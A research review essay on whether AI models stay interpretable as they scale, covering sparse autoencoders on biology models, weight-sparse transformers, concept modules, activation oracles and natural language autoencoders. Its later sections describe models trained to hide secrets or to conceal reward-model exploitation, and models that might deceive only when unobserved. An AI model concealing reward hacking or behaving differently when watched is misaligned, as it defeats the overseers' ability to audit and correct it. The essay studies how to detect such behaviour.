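The same team later trained SAEs on the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2, again with 10,240 features per layer. According to their documentation, *Sparse Autoencoders for ESM-2 (650M)*, these captured more known biological concepts than the SAEs for the small model. So people found more concepts they recognised in a model 80 times the size, which counts against a drift towards alien concepts. But unfamiliar concepts could still have multiplied faster, because the count covers only known ones.

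Researchers have since moved on to much larger models. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extended the method to the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, which supplies the input for a program that predicts how proteins fold. Biohub's 6-billion-parameter protein model, *ESMC 6B*, comes with an SAE whose features all have written descriptions. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 agents wrote the descriptions and assigned 3,096 features to structural motifs, 2,984 to binding sites and 1,189 to the chemical reactions that enzymes carry out.

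It would be easy to line these figures up and conclude that legibility is soaring.

| Model | What it learned from | What counted as understanding a feature | Share of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 8 million parameters | Protein sequences | Its activity overlaps well with a Swiss-Prot annotation | Under 20% |
| Geneformer | Gene activity in single cells | It has a statistically significant link to an entry in one of five databases | 52% |
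| ESMC, 6 billion parameters | Protein sequences | GPT-5 wrote a description of it | 100% |

The standards are different. An AI system will describe any feature if asked, so the last figure measures how thoroughly GPT-5 worked, not how many of its descriptions are right.

The Geneformer figure comes from *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), which found 82,525 working features across the model's 18 layers. A statistical link is a looser standard than a close overlap, which probably explains part of the gap with ESM-2. The features contained a lot of organised biology but little about how genes control one another. Later layers were also harder to summarise, with the SAE accounting for 85% of the variance in the fourth and fifth layers but only 77% in the last one. These results show that even a high rate of matches can leave out something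 biologists care about, but they don't show that the missing part is alien.

A fair test would apply the same matching rule to models of several sizes and report the share of features that match, the share of known concepts that have a feature, and the reconstruction error. The protein studies described here don't do that. Size would also be an imperfect stand-in for capability. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that compared protein models of different sizes and found that only structure-related tasks improved with size.

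### A clean label that didn't travel

Evo 2 is a DNA model trained on the genomes of many species. Its developers reported that one of its SAE features is active on prophages, stretches of viral DNA that have become part of a bacterium's genome. The finding is impressive because the model's training data did not label prophages.

*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the feature on new genomes. The feature was active in exactly the right places in some genomes, but in others it was noisy throughout or active in regions unrelated to prophages. Detection based on this one feature averaged 0.636 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations to find prophages reached 0.680.

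That is a very good result for a feature that emerged without any labels, but it would still be a mistake to assume that the feature means "prophage" in a genome nobody had checked. The best-known readable features are often the ones that looked cleanest in the data where researchers found them, and the prophage feature shows how much more accurate a label can seem in that data than it is elsewhere.

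People also have few features of this kind to work with. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* trained new SAEs on Evo 2, with up to 32,768 features each, and had 15 biologically relevant features from earlier work to compare them with.

### What are the unmatched features?

More than 80% of the features in the small ESM-2 model matched nothing in Swiss-Prot. They could be unfamiliar biology, but a feature can also fail to match because nobody has recorded something that biologists would recognise at once. The databases have large gaps. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that as of 2025, the main catalogue of short functional patterns in the proteins of complex organisms contained only about 350 entries, because finding each one takes a lot of laboratory work.

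Simon and Zou found a case of this in a feature that is active in the Nudix box, a well-known pattern in certain enzymes. The feature was also strongly active in a protein that had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. They checked another database, which listed a Nudix pattern in that protein, so the model was right and the apparent error was a gap in Swiss-Prot.

The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write and test explanations for features that had no annotation. Across 1,200 features, the median explanation score was 0.72, and scores were nearly as high for features that poorly matched Swiss-Prot annotations. This is encouraging, but Claude also saw database information about each protein, so it could sometimes have predicted well by recognising the type of protein, without understanding which part of it the feature responds to.

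Adams and colleagues, who studied the 650-million-parameter model, offer another mundane explanation. Many features are specific to one protein family, a group of proteins with a common ancestor. One, for example, responds strongly to the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down antibiotics, but barely responds to similar helices elsewhere. The model also has separate features for the start of a helix and for helices buried inside a protein, while a biologist might use one concept for all of them. Such features are narrower than human concepts but not strange. Adams and colleagues also cite evidence that protein models mostly store common patterns instead of learning the physics of how proteins fold. If so, a model can outperform people by memorizing far more sequences than anyone could, while using only concepts that a biologist would understand.

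Other features predict something useful but have no known role. Adams and colleagues trained probes on SAE features to predict properties such as the temperature at which a protein unfolds. Some of the most useful features corresponded to known causes, which suggests that the method works. Adams and colleagues treat the others as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* did the same for nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and found features pointing to amino acids that might stabilise them in ways not yet described. Experts had to interpret the features by hand, and the candidates have not yet been tested experimentally.

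*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) did compare features with laboratory measurements, using mutations that change one amino acid. For each mutation, the researchers counted the positions at which it pushed a feature, such as one for a kinase domain, below its normal activity. The higher this count, the more the mutation damaged the protein in experiments that make many mutated versions and measure how well each one works. The researchers hadn't used those measurements to train the features, so this is a real test. But they had already named the features by matching them to annotations, so the result confirms that known concepts mean what people thought they meant and doesn't reveal a new one.

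Onkar Gujral, who led a separate study of protein SAEs, told MIT News that people might learn new biology from opening up models once the models become much more powerful.

### How to test a feature that has no name

Suppose an SAE for a protein model has a feature that matches no annotation. In the proteins that activate it most, it is always active on a tryptophan (W) with a histidine (H) four positions later. Because histidine often binds metals, biologists guess that the pattern helps proteins hold a copper ion. This feature and the numbers below are invented.

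The researchers first check whether the description is right. They fix its wording, then test it on protein families they did not use to write it. They choose 100 places where W and H are four positions apart and 100 decoys where the gap is three or five. The feature is active at 88 of the first group and 6 of the decoys, so it follows the spacing. The test needs new families because related proteins share long stretches of sequence, and a feature that recognised one family would seem to follow any pattern its members had in common. The researchers should also train a second SAE from a different random start to see whether the feature appears again.

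Next they test whether the model uses the feature. They hide the letter four places after a W and strengthen the feature at the W. The model's probability for H rises from 10% to 60%, and strengthening a random feature by the same amount has no effect. Simon and Zou ran a real experiment like this one. In collagen, the protein that gives skin its strength, every third amino acid is glycine. They strengthened three features for this pattern at a single glycine, and the model became more likely to predict another glycine three places later. Features for glycine in general affected only the position where they were strengthened.

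A feature can pass both tests and still have nothing to do with biology. Laboratories often attach a run of six histidines to a protein to make it easier to purify. If sequences like that were common in the training data, learning the pattern would help a model predict them. The feature for that pattern would be predictable and the model would use it, but it would reflect a laboratory practice.

Only an experiment on the protein can settle this. The researchers make three versions of a protein that contains the pattern: a normal one, one with a different amino acid in place of the H, and one with a similar replacement elsewhere in the chain. If only the second version stops binding copper, and it still folds properly, the guess about copper has good support. They then repeat the experiment in unrelated proteins.

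| Prediction in new families | Effect of changing the feature | Laboratory result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Not tested | Not tested | The description is wrong, or the SAE produced a feature with no stable meaning |
| Succeeds | None | Not tested | The pattern is in the data, but the model doesn't rely on this feature for it |
| Succeeds | As expected | Copper binding doesn't change | A quirk of the data, or a real pattern with some other function |
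| Succeeds | As expected | Copper binding stops and folding is normal | A real function that nobody had recorded |

The third row is the difficult case because a failed experiment is only evidence that the pattern doesn't bind copper. The pattern could still bind zinc or help the protein attach to a partner. Ruling out one function is easier than ruling out all of them, so researchers will rarely be able to prove that an unnamed feature is meaningless.

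### What replaces the laboratory for a language model?

The same laboratory could test a language model's feature for metal-binding sites. Suppose instead that a feature is active while a model plans a negotiation and seems to track some aspect of the other side's position that people have no word for. Researchers can check a description of the feature on new conversations, and they can strengthen or suppress it, but they have no physical object like a protein to measure separately from the model.

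If the concept is about the world, it ought to help with problems whose answers people can check without asking the model. The chess study suggests teaching the concept to people, or to a weaker model, and seeing whether they improve on problems they haven't seen. Researchers could check the answers with a proof checker in mathematics and against actual events in forecasting. The check has to be independent of the model, which wasn't quite true in the chess study, where the grandmasters' answers counted as right if they matched AlphaZero's. A stricter version would have had the grandmasters play on from the positions to see whether they won more often.

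For safety, people usually need to know what the model does with a concept, whether or not the concept is a good one. Researchers could test this on the model's own behaviour, rather than in a laboratory, by predicting what the model will do in a new situation when the feature is active and how that will change when they suppress the feature. Even this can be difficult. McGrath and colleagues point out that some chess concepts can't vary separately, since a queen that is shielding its king can't move out of danger without exposing the king to check. Changing the activations directly avoids that problem, but may put the network into a state that no real position would produce.

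Testing a model's behaviour is also less reliable than testing a protein, which either binds copper or doesn't, whether or not anyone is watching. If the unnamed feature were involved in misleading people, and the model used it only when it was unlikely to be caught, researchers would have to create a situation that the model treated as real. Otherwise, a feature for deception and a harmless feature that is rarely active could give the same results in every test.

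## Can models be trained to stay legible as they grow?

Most of the studies so far tried to interpret finished models. Legibility also depends on how developers design and train a model. Grouped query attention may concentrate circuits in fewer places, and DINOv3's training may have made its features easier to recognise by keeping them local, but developers adopted both methods for other reasons. If developers made legibility a goal of training, legibility might not have to decline as models became more capable.

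OpenAI and Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, have tried to train models to stay legible as they grow. OpenAI removed most of the connections inside a model so that people could trace the rest. Guide Labs gave its models a list of human concepts and trained them to use it.

### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of other units, so even a simple behaviour can involve a huge number of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models with nearly all of these connections removed. After each training step, they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept over the first half of training, from all the weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

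Limiting each neuron to a few connections discourages superposition, because the neuron can't easily spread a concept across many others or contribute to many unrelated computations.

The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every neuron or similar unit a switch. Turning a unit off froze its activation at its average value. A program then searched for the settings that minimised

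$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda k$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the loss on the task, $k$ is the number of units left on, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. They usually looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

One study compared a sparse model with an ordinary one that was equally good at predicting code. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. This is good evidence that capability alone doesn't determine how complicated a model's circuits are.

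The circuit for quotation marks has just 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the quoted text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

Another circuit determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Understanding this let Gao and colleagues predict an error in a situation they hadn't used to find the circuit. They reasoned that a long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

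They interpreted only three circuits this closely, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day.

### Pruning can invent a circuit

A program that searches through enough combinations of units may assemble a circuit that the model never used. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple English stories and mostly reproduced the finding of smaller circuits. Drori then used the pruning program to search for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, answering "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The program found one with about 30 units that was more than 95% accurate, while a circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10.

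Pruning also produced circuits that behaved differently from the model. One task used sentences about two people, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" for the first person mentioned. Drori pruned the model 100 times using only sentences where the genders differed, and 77 attempts reached the target loss. When the genders matched, the original model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits failed almost completely. They must have been using a shortcut that the full model didn't rely on.

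Drori attributes the problem to the pruning method rather than to sparse training, and notes that setting pruned units to zero, instead of freezing them at their averages, may have made it worse. The quotation mark and bracket circuits have more support than Drori's, since Gao and colleagues tested them by hand and used one to predict the full model's mistakes. But the 16-fold figure depends on automatic pruning across all 20 tasks, and Drori recommends checking whether the figure holds with a pruning method that finds more faithful circuits.

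### Explaining one weight at a time

Another way to test sparse models is to examine what each remaining weight does, without choosing a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most. An AI model then wrote up to 100 short descriptions of what those places had in common, each as a small program that could check new text.

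To score a description, they restored the weight only where the description applied. If $L$ is the model's normal loss, $L_0$ is its loss without the weight, and $L_f$ is its loss with the weight partly restored, the share of the effect recovered is

$$R = \frac{L_0-L_f}{L_0-L}$$

A description counted as good if restoring the weight only where the description applied recovered at least 75% of the effect, and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. The description also couldn't apply to more than half of the text. One weight in OpenAI's model passed easily with the description "the word is *import* or *from*", two words that Python uses to load other code.

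The table shows how many weights had a description that worked reliably on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Share of nonzero weights |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model with the same design | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they share a design and training data, though they differ in capability. Sparse training clearly helped, but even in the best model 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. The method may have missed simple purposes for some of these, because the descriptions could refer to little more than nearby words. Even a successful description covers only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

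### Do sparse models stay legible as they grow?

When Gao and colleagues made a model wider but kept the same number of nonzero weights, it got better at predicting code and its circuits became smaller. The wider model spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer, and training has more freedom in where to put them. When they instead kept the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, the circuits also became smaller, but the model got worse at predicting code.

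Longer training also made the models better at predicting code, but it generally made their circuits larger. Extra capability therefore came with simpler circuits in only one of the two cases.

The favourable trend also covers only small models. Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, thousands of times as many.

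Another obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable ordinary models, both to train and to run. AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and weights scattered among zeros don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues report that an Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks but only about 60 trillion otherwise. They expect better software to narrow the gap but not close it.

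*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* concludes that training frontier models with sparse weights will be infeasible. In a forum post, *The Difference between Activation Sparsity, Circuit Sparsity, and Weight Sparsity*, Gao describes having to train a new model as a downside the team accepts to get clean circuits.

It is also unclear whether the method would work on complicated behaviour. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Gao's forum announcement of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), asked how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that even if the method scales, the circuits for complex behaviour would be enormous, and people might need AI to make sense of them. They also think capable models may do some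 things in ways that have no simple description.

### Building a list of concepts into a model

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) leave most of the transformer unchanged and insert a concept module between the last layer and the step that turns activations into predictions. They work at Guide Labs, so they have a commercial interest in showing that the approach works.

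The module splits the final activations into three parts:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is a sum of directions for named concepts, $\hat{u}$ is a sum of directions for concepts the model learns without labels, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The final step is linear, so researchers can calculate exactly how much each concept adds to the score of each possible word.

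The names come from a library of more than 33,000 concepts. To build it, the team divided 6.6 million documents into about 44 million short passages and had an AI model tag each one with its topic, purpose, tone and other properties. They grouped and filtered the tags to produce the library, then trained a smaller model to label 11 billion passages of training data.

Madsen and colleagues showed people words unusually common in passages about a concept and asked them to rate how well different names fitted those words, without telling them where the names came from. A sample of the library's names scored 3.98 out of 5, against 3.50 for names that other participants had written and 2.72 for the names of similar concepts. These scores suggest that most of the library's names make sense, but the experiment didn't test whether the model uses the concepts as their names suggest.

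### Four measures that improve with scale

Madsen and colleagues use four measures of interpretability. Concept loss measures how poorly the module detects which named concepts occur in a passage. Independence loss measures how much the named and unlabelled parts overlap. Concept contribution is the share of a prediction that comes from concepts rather than the remainder. Known concept alignment is an AI judge's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well a concept's name fits the words that the concept makes more likely.

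They trained models of many sizes over three orders of magnitude of computation. Half predicted text one token at a time, and half were diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens in blocks. All four measures improved with computation in both kinds of model. Detection and independence improved mainly with the number of parameters, alignment improved mainly with the amount of training data, and contribution depended on both. A developer with a fixed budget therefore can't get the best result on every measure at once.

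Guide Labs then used the smaller diffusion models to forecast the results for Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. A simpler forecast used only total computation, and a more detailed one used the numbers of parameters and training tokens separately.

| Measure | Better if | Forecast from computation | Forecast from parameters and data | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
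| Independence loss | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Three of the four forecasts were close. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the fourth result, independence loss, as better than predicted, but this is true only against the simpler of two forecasts. The loss was about two and a half times as high as the detailed formula predicted, even though that formula had fitted the smaller models better.

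Independence loss also rose sharply in the last third of the main training run, peaking at about 2.7, a problem that hadn't appeared in the smaller runs. Madsen and colleagues traced this to hiding too much of the text and to relying more on the module's own guesses about which concepts were present. They changed several parts of the training method and continued for another 150 billion tokens, which lowered the loss from 1.91 to 1.55. The value in the table therefore comes from the repaired model, whose training method differed from the one behind the forecasts.

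The two formulas also give different predictions for much larger models. For concept contribution, the simpler formula approaches 1.0, but the detailed one levels off at 0.864, which Steerling-8B has already exceeded. For alignment, the simpler formula levels off at 3.92, while the detailed one approaches the maximum of 5. The data don't yet show how far either measure will rise.

### Are larger models really easier to understand?

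Guide Labs presents these results as evidence against the view that larger models are harder to interpret. The results show that larger models can get better at using a list of human concepts when developers train them to, but they don't show whether people understand a larger share of what the models have learned.

Concept contribution is the measure closest to coverage, but it counts unlabelled concepts as if people understood them. If the model's score for the word "Austin" got 1 point from named concepts, 7 from unlabelled ones and 2 from the remainder, concept contribution would be (1 + 7)/10, or 80%, although named concepts supplied only 10% of the score. Steerling-8B's figure of 87.6% therefore doesn't show whether the model relies mostly on named concepts or barely uses them.

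This matters more as models grow, because the library stays the same size. A larger model learns facts and skills that aren't in the library, and it can use them only through the unlabelled concepts or the remainder. As with SAE features, good scores for the named concepts wouldn't measure how much of the model's knowledge they covered. If a superhuman model developed a concept that people lacked, that concept would by definition be in the unlabelled part, unless it leaked into the named part.

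Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that such leaks can happen. For example, a concept named "sports" might also carry information about gender. Its effect on the output could still be calculated exactly, but its name wouldn't fully describe what it represents. Their training method tries to limit leaks by often replacing the model's guesses with the correct labels.

Two of the other measures are also hard to interpret. Almost all of the 33,000 concepts are absent from any given passage, so concept loss is always tiny. If a passage contained ten concepts, a module that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would score about 0.003, not far from Steerling-8B's 0.002. Independence loss depends on the size of the activations as well as how much the two parts overlap, so it would fall if the activations shrank.

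Alignment is easier to interpret, but the AI judge is the same model that tagged the original passages. It also rates only which words a concept promotes, which is a narrow test for a concept like irony. A stricter test is to strengthen a concept and see whether it appears in the model's writing. When Madsen and colleagues did this after the main training, roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active at any strength. Further training on this task improved the results.

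The module is also at the end of the network, so it can break down the final activations but can't explain how the earlier layers produced them. A model could reason its way to a misleading answer in those layers, and the module might show only that the answer concerned finance and had a formal tone. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. The unlabelled concepts give researchers a fixed set of directions with known effects on the output, but someone would still have to work out what each one means.

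### What does the concept module cost?

The module seemed to raise the loss by less as models grew. Among the models that predict one token at a time, ten times as much computation cut the loss by about 13% without the module and 15% with it. For diffusion models, the figures were about 11% and 15%. But these trends probably understate how much the module raises the loss at large scales. The module made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and only 4% in Steerling-8B, so it put the small models at a disadvantage that faded with scale. Once that disadvantage is gone, there is no reason to expect the loss to keep falling faster than it does in ordinary models.

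Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with other developers' models. Measuring the module's effect on performance directly would require training a second 8-billion-parameter model without it. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, slightly ahead of Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B but behind four newer models that scored between 60.0% and 67.3%. The gap was wider after training to follow instructions, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and the three strongest models in the comparison scored between 51.7% and 55.4%.

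The other models all used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so Steerling-8B would probably have trailed the best of them even without the module. Its training data also contained little mathematics or code at first. The comparison suggests that the module doesn't ruin performance, but these other differences make it impossible to tell how much of the gap is due to the module.

The team's decision to keep the remainder is clearer evidence of a trade-off between capability and interpretability, even with a concept module that has room for unlabelled concepts. Removing the remainder would have forced every prediction to go through concepts, raising concept contribution to 100%. But when the team tried this in models with about a billion parameters, the models lost too much capability.

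### Would developers pay for it?

No frontier developer is likely to accept the cost of weight-sparse training. It requires 100 to 1,000 times the computation, so a model that would normally cost $100 million to train would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, and each answer would also cost far more.

Developers might consider the concept module because it would account for less than 1% of the parameters in a frontier model, and customers might like being able to adjust a model's concepts directly. But a developer would be risking an expensive training run on a method that has been through only one run at the scale of Steerling-8B. That run used about a quarter of the computation that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and it developed an unexpected fault near the end. Even a small loss of capability could also put a company at a disadvantage against rivals that don't use the method, unless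 customers or regulators demand legible models.

Developers could keep an ordinary model and train a sparse one to help explain it, which would avoid much of the inefficiency of relying on a sparse model alone. Gao and colleagues tried this by adding bridges, which translate activations between the two models at each layer. In one test, the models processed text that opened with a double quotation mark. The researchers changed the unit in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, then used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect. Both tests used models with only four layers.

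For frontier models, Gao and colleagues suggest building a bridged sparse model for one important area, such as deception or refusal, instead of for everything the model does. This would take much less compute, but researchers would need to know which situations to include. If the frontier model deceived people only in situations nobody had thought of, the sparse model would have had no examples of it to learn from.

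## Can AI interpreters read what people cannot?

Hubinger suggests that AI help could remove the final drop in Olah's curve. This depends on having a person whose AI systems do much of the reading, which *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* calls an "amplified overseer". Legibility to that overseer might keep rising, or at least level off, as models surpass human ability.

To be useful, an AI interpreter has to extract something true from the subject model, and a person has to understand its report and have good reason to believe it. Extraction has improved quickly since 2023, but finding good reasons to believe the reports has been harder.

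### Describing every neuron in a model

The simplest AI interpreter is an explainer model like the one Bills and colleagues used, which describes what the passages that most activate a neuron have in common. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research organisation, made this cheap enough to cover all 458,752 MLP neurons in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Their explainer, a specially trained GPT-4o-mini, wrote 25 candidate descriptions at a time. A second model predicted the neuron's activations from each candidate, and the researchers kept the one that gave the best predictions.

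On 100 random neurons, these descriptions averaged an explanation score of 0.61. A human expert's descriptions averaged 0.55, even though the expert could revise each one to raise its score. The expert took about 3.6 minutes per neuron, so one person working full time would need roughly 14 years to describe the whole model. The automated method cost about $21,000.

This is a huge gain in speed, but it doesn't show that AI can read neurons that people can't, since the same neurons tended to be hard for both. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) found that larger explainers wrote better descriptions of SAE features, but that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little higher than a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and both were close to a person. The researchers had tuned their prompts for Llama, which may have held Claude back.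 Today's models are far stronger than either, but a better explainer won't remove the limit if it comes from having to describe a polysemantic neuron in one sentence.

Paulo and colleagues also point out that what activates a feature gets harder to describe as the subject model becomes more capable. An explainer has to approximate all the computation leading up to the feature, which may be too hard if the subject is very capable. The feature's effect on the output can be simpler. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words about reputation, but the researchers found no simple description of the inputs that activate it. A weaker explainer might therefore still describe what a stronger model's feature does, even if it can't work out when the feature activates.

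### Fluent descriptions can be wrong

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* audited 300 neuron descriptions that GPT-4 had written and scored at 0.8 or higher, and found high error rates. Only 64% of the test cases that fitted a description activated the neuron, and the descriptions covered only half of the cases that did activate it. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

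GPT-4's scores were no help in telling the better descriptions from the worse ones. Within this group, the correlation between score and accuracy was −0.1. The reason is that GPT-4 tested each description on only ten passages, five that strongly activated the neuron and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake is visible only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If 1% of all passages do, the chance of drawing at least one is

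$$1-(1-0.01)^5 \approx 4.9\%$$

so the wrong description would usually get a perfect score.

The audit's other finding was that the neurons had little of the effect their descriptions implied. The researchers tested this with prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". They replaced a neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about a different year, which should have changed the answer if the neuron represented the year.

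Choi and colleagues also scored their descriptions mostly on strongly activating passages, so their score of 0.61 may be too high as well. They warn that because they trained the model that predicts activations on AI-written descriptions, it may have learned connections between wording and activations that people wouldn't see. A description could then score well while being less clear to a human reader.

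### Asking a copy of the model

Other researchers train a language model to answer questions about activations directly, without first analyzing neurons or features. Pan and colleagues introduced this task, called LatentQA, in 2024. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained models for it on a much wider mix of examples.

An activation oracle starts as a copy of the subject model. Researchers write a question with a few placeholder tokens in front of it and add the subject's activations at those positions. If $h$ is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and $v$ is the one from the subject, the oracle continues from

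$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

which rescales the added activation to match the size of the oracle's own. Training used about a million examples, including yes-or-no questions about a text and exercises in guessing the words just before or after it.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. One group, based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, had learned to give hints about a secret word without using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the models' internals. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that followed concealed instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles' training data included no activations from models with planted secrets.

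Because the oracle is a copy of its subject, it becomes stronger whenever the subject does, which is close to what Hubinger hoped for. It is unclear whether stronger pairs do better. On a task that involved recovering facts about invented people, an oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35% of the time, while oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time. But the researchers trained the Claude oracle differently, so the gap may have nothing to do with capability. More varied training data helped more consistently, though the gains can be small. In *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), training on text the subject had written raised a combined score from 0.244 to 0.274.

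Oracles also guess when they should express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test of released oracles on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. One remedy it describes is to sample several answers and keep only those that agree.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

A researcher who asks an oracle whether a model has represented the user as Russian may get a yes because the question makes that answer sound plausible. The method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by explaining activations without a question.

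A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, both based on the subject. The verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a short English description $z$. The reconstructor sees only the description and produces its own estimate of the activation, $\hat{h}(z)$. Training adjusts both to reduce

$$\lVert h-\hat{h}(z)\rVert^2$$

This resembles an SAE with English text in place of a dictionary of features, and nobody has to know the right description in advance. For three Claude models, the reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the activations. On tests with known answers, the descriptions became more informative during training. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6, the most capable of the three, did best on four of five tests. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against treating this as a comparison of sizes, since the training budgets differed.

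Anthropic used the method while auditing Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before anything in the message obviously suggested it, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They then found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. Questioning an oracle would probably not have led them to these examples.

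Individual claims in the descriptions are much less reliable than their themes. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced it by rewarding accurate claims briefly at the end of training. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that longer training without the reward could improve the reconstructions but make the descriptions worse at revealing some kinds of information, such as how an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had solved a mathematics problem.

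In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) proposes that the false claims occur because training never requires a description to rule anything out. As evidence, Denamganaï used the reconstructor to compare how closely different descriptions matched the same activation. The verbaliser's own description matched more closely than descriptions taken from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when it was compared with a copy that had one claim changed to something false, the original matched more closely only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that isn't clearly better than guessing.

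*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the more general point that a description can contain enough information to rebuild an activation without being a true account of it. A description that names the wrong chronicle still identifies the right period of Korean history, and that may be all the reconstructor needs.

### Planted goals and real ones

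An explainer that works from a fixed set of passages can't look for "2001", but an interpretability agent can because it chooses its own experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a tool that lets an agent move activations from one prompt to another and see how the model's predictions change. This is the kind of test that changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

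Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an agent the harder job of investigating a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. One invented flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The training data included a fictional Oxford study listing the flaws, and the model had learned to conceal that it was exploiting them. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the model and read its activations through an autoencoder. It sometimes identified the underlying cause of the model's behavior without access to the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. The researchers used only one model as the agent, so the experiment doesn't show whether a stronger one would do better.

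The success also depended on knowledge that a real auditor wouldn't have. The researchers placed the autoencoder just before the model's midpoint because earlier work had found a relevant feature there. Descriptions from autoencoders placed two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the idea of exploiting a reward model. An auditor who didn't already know the secret could have found those descriptions informative without being able to tell that the main point was missing.

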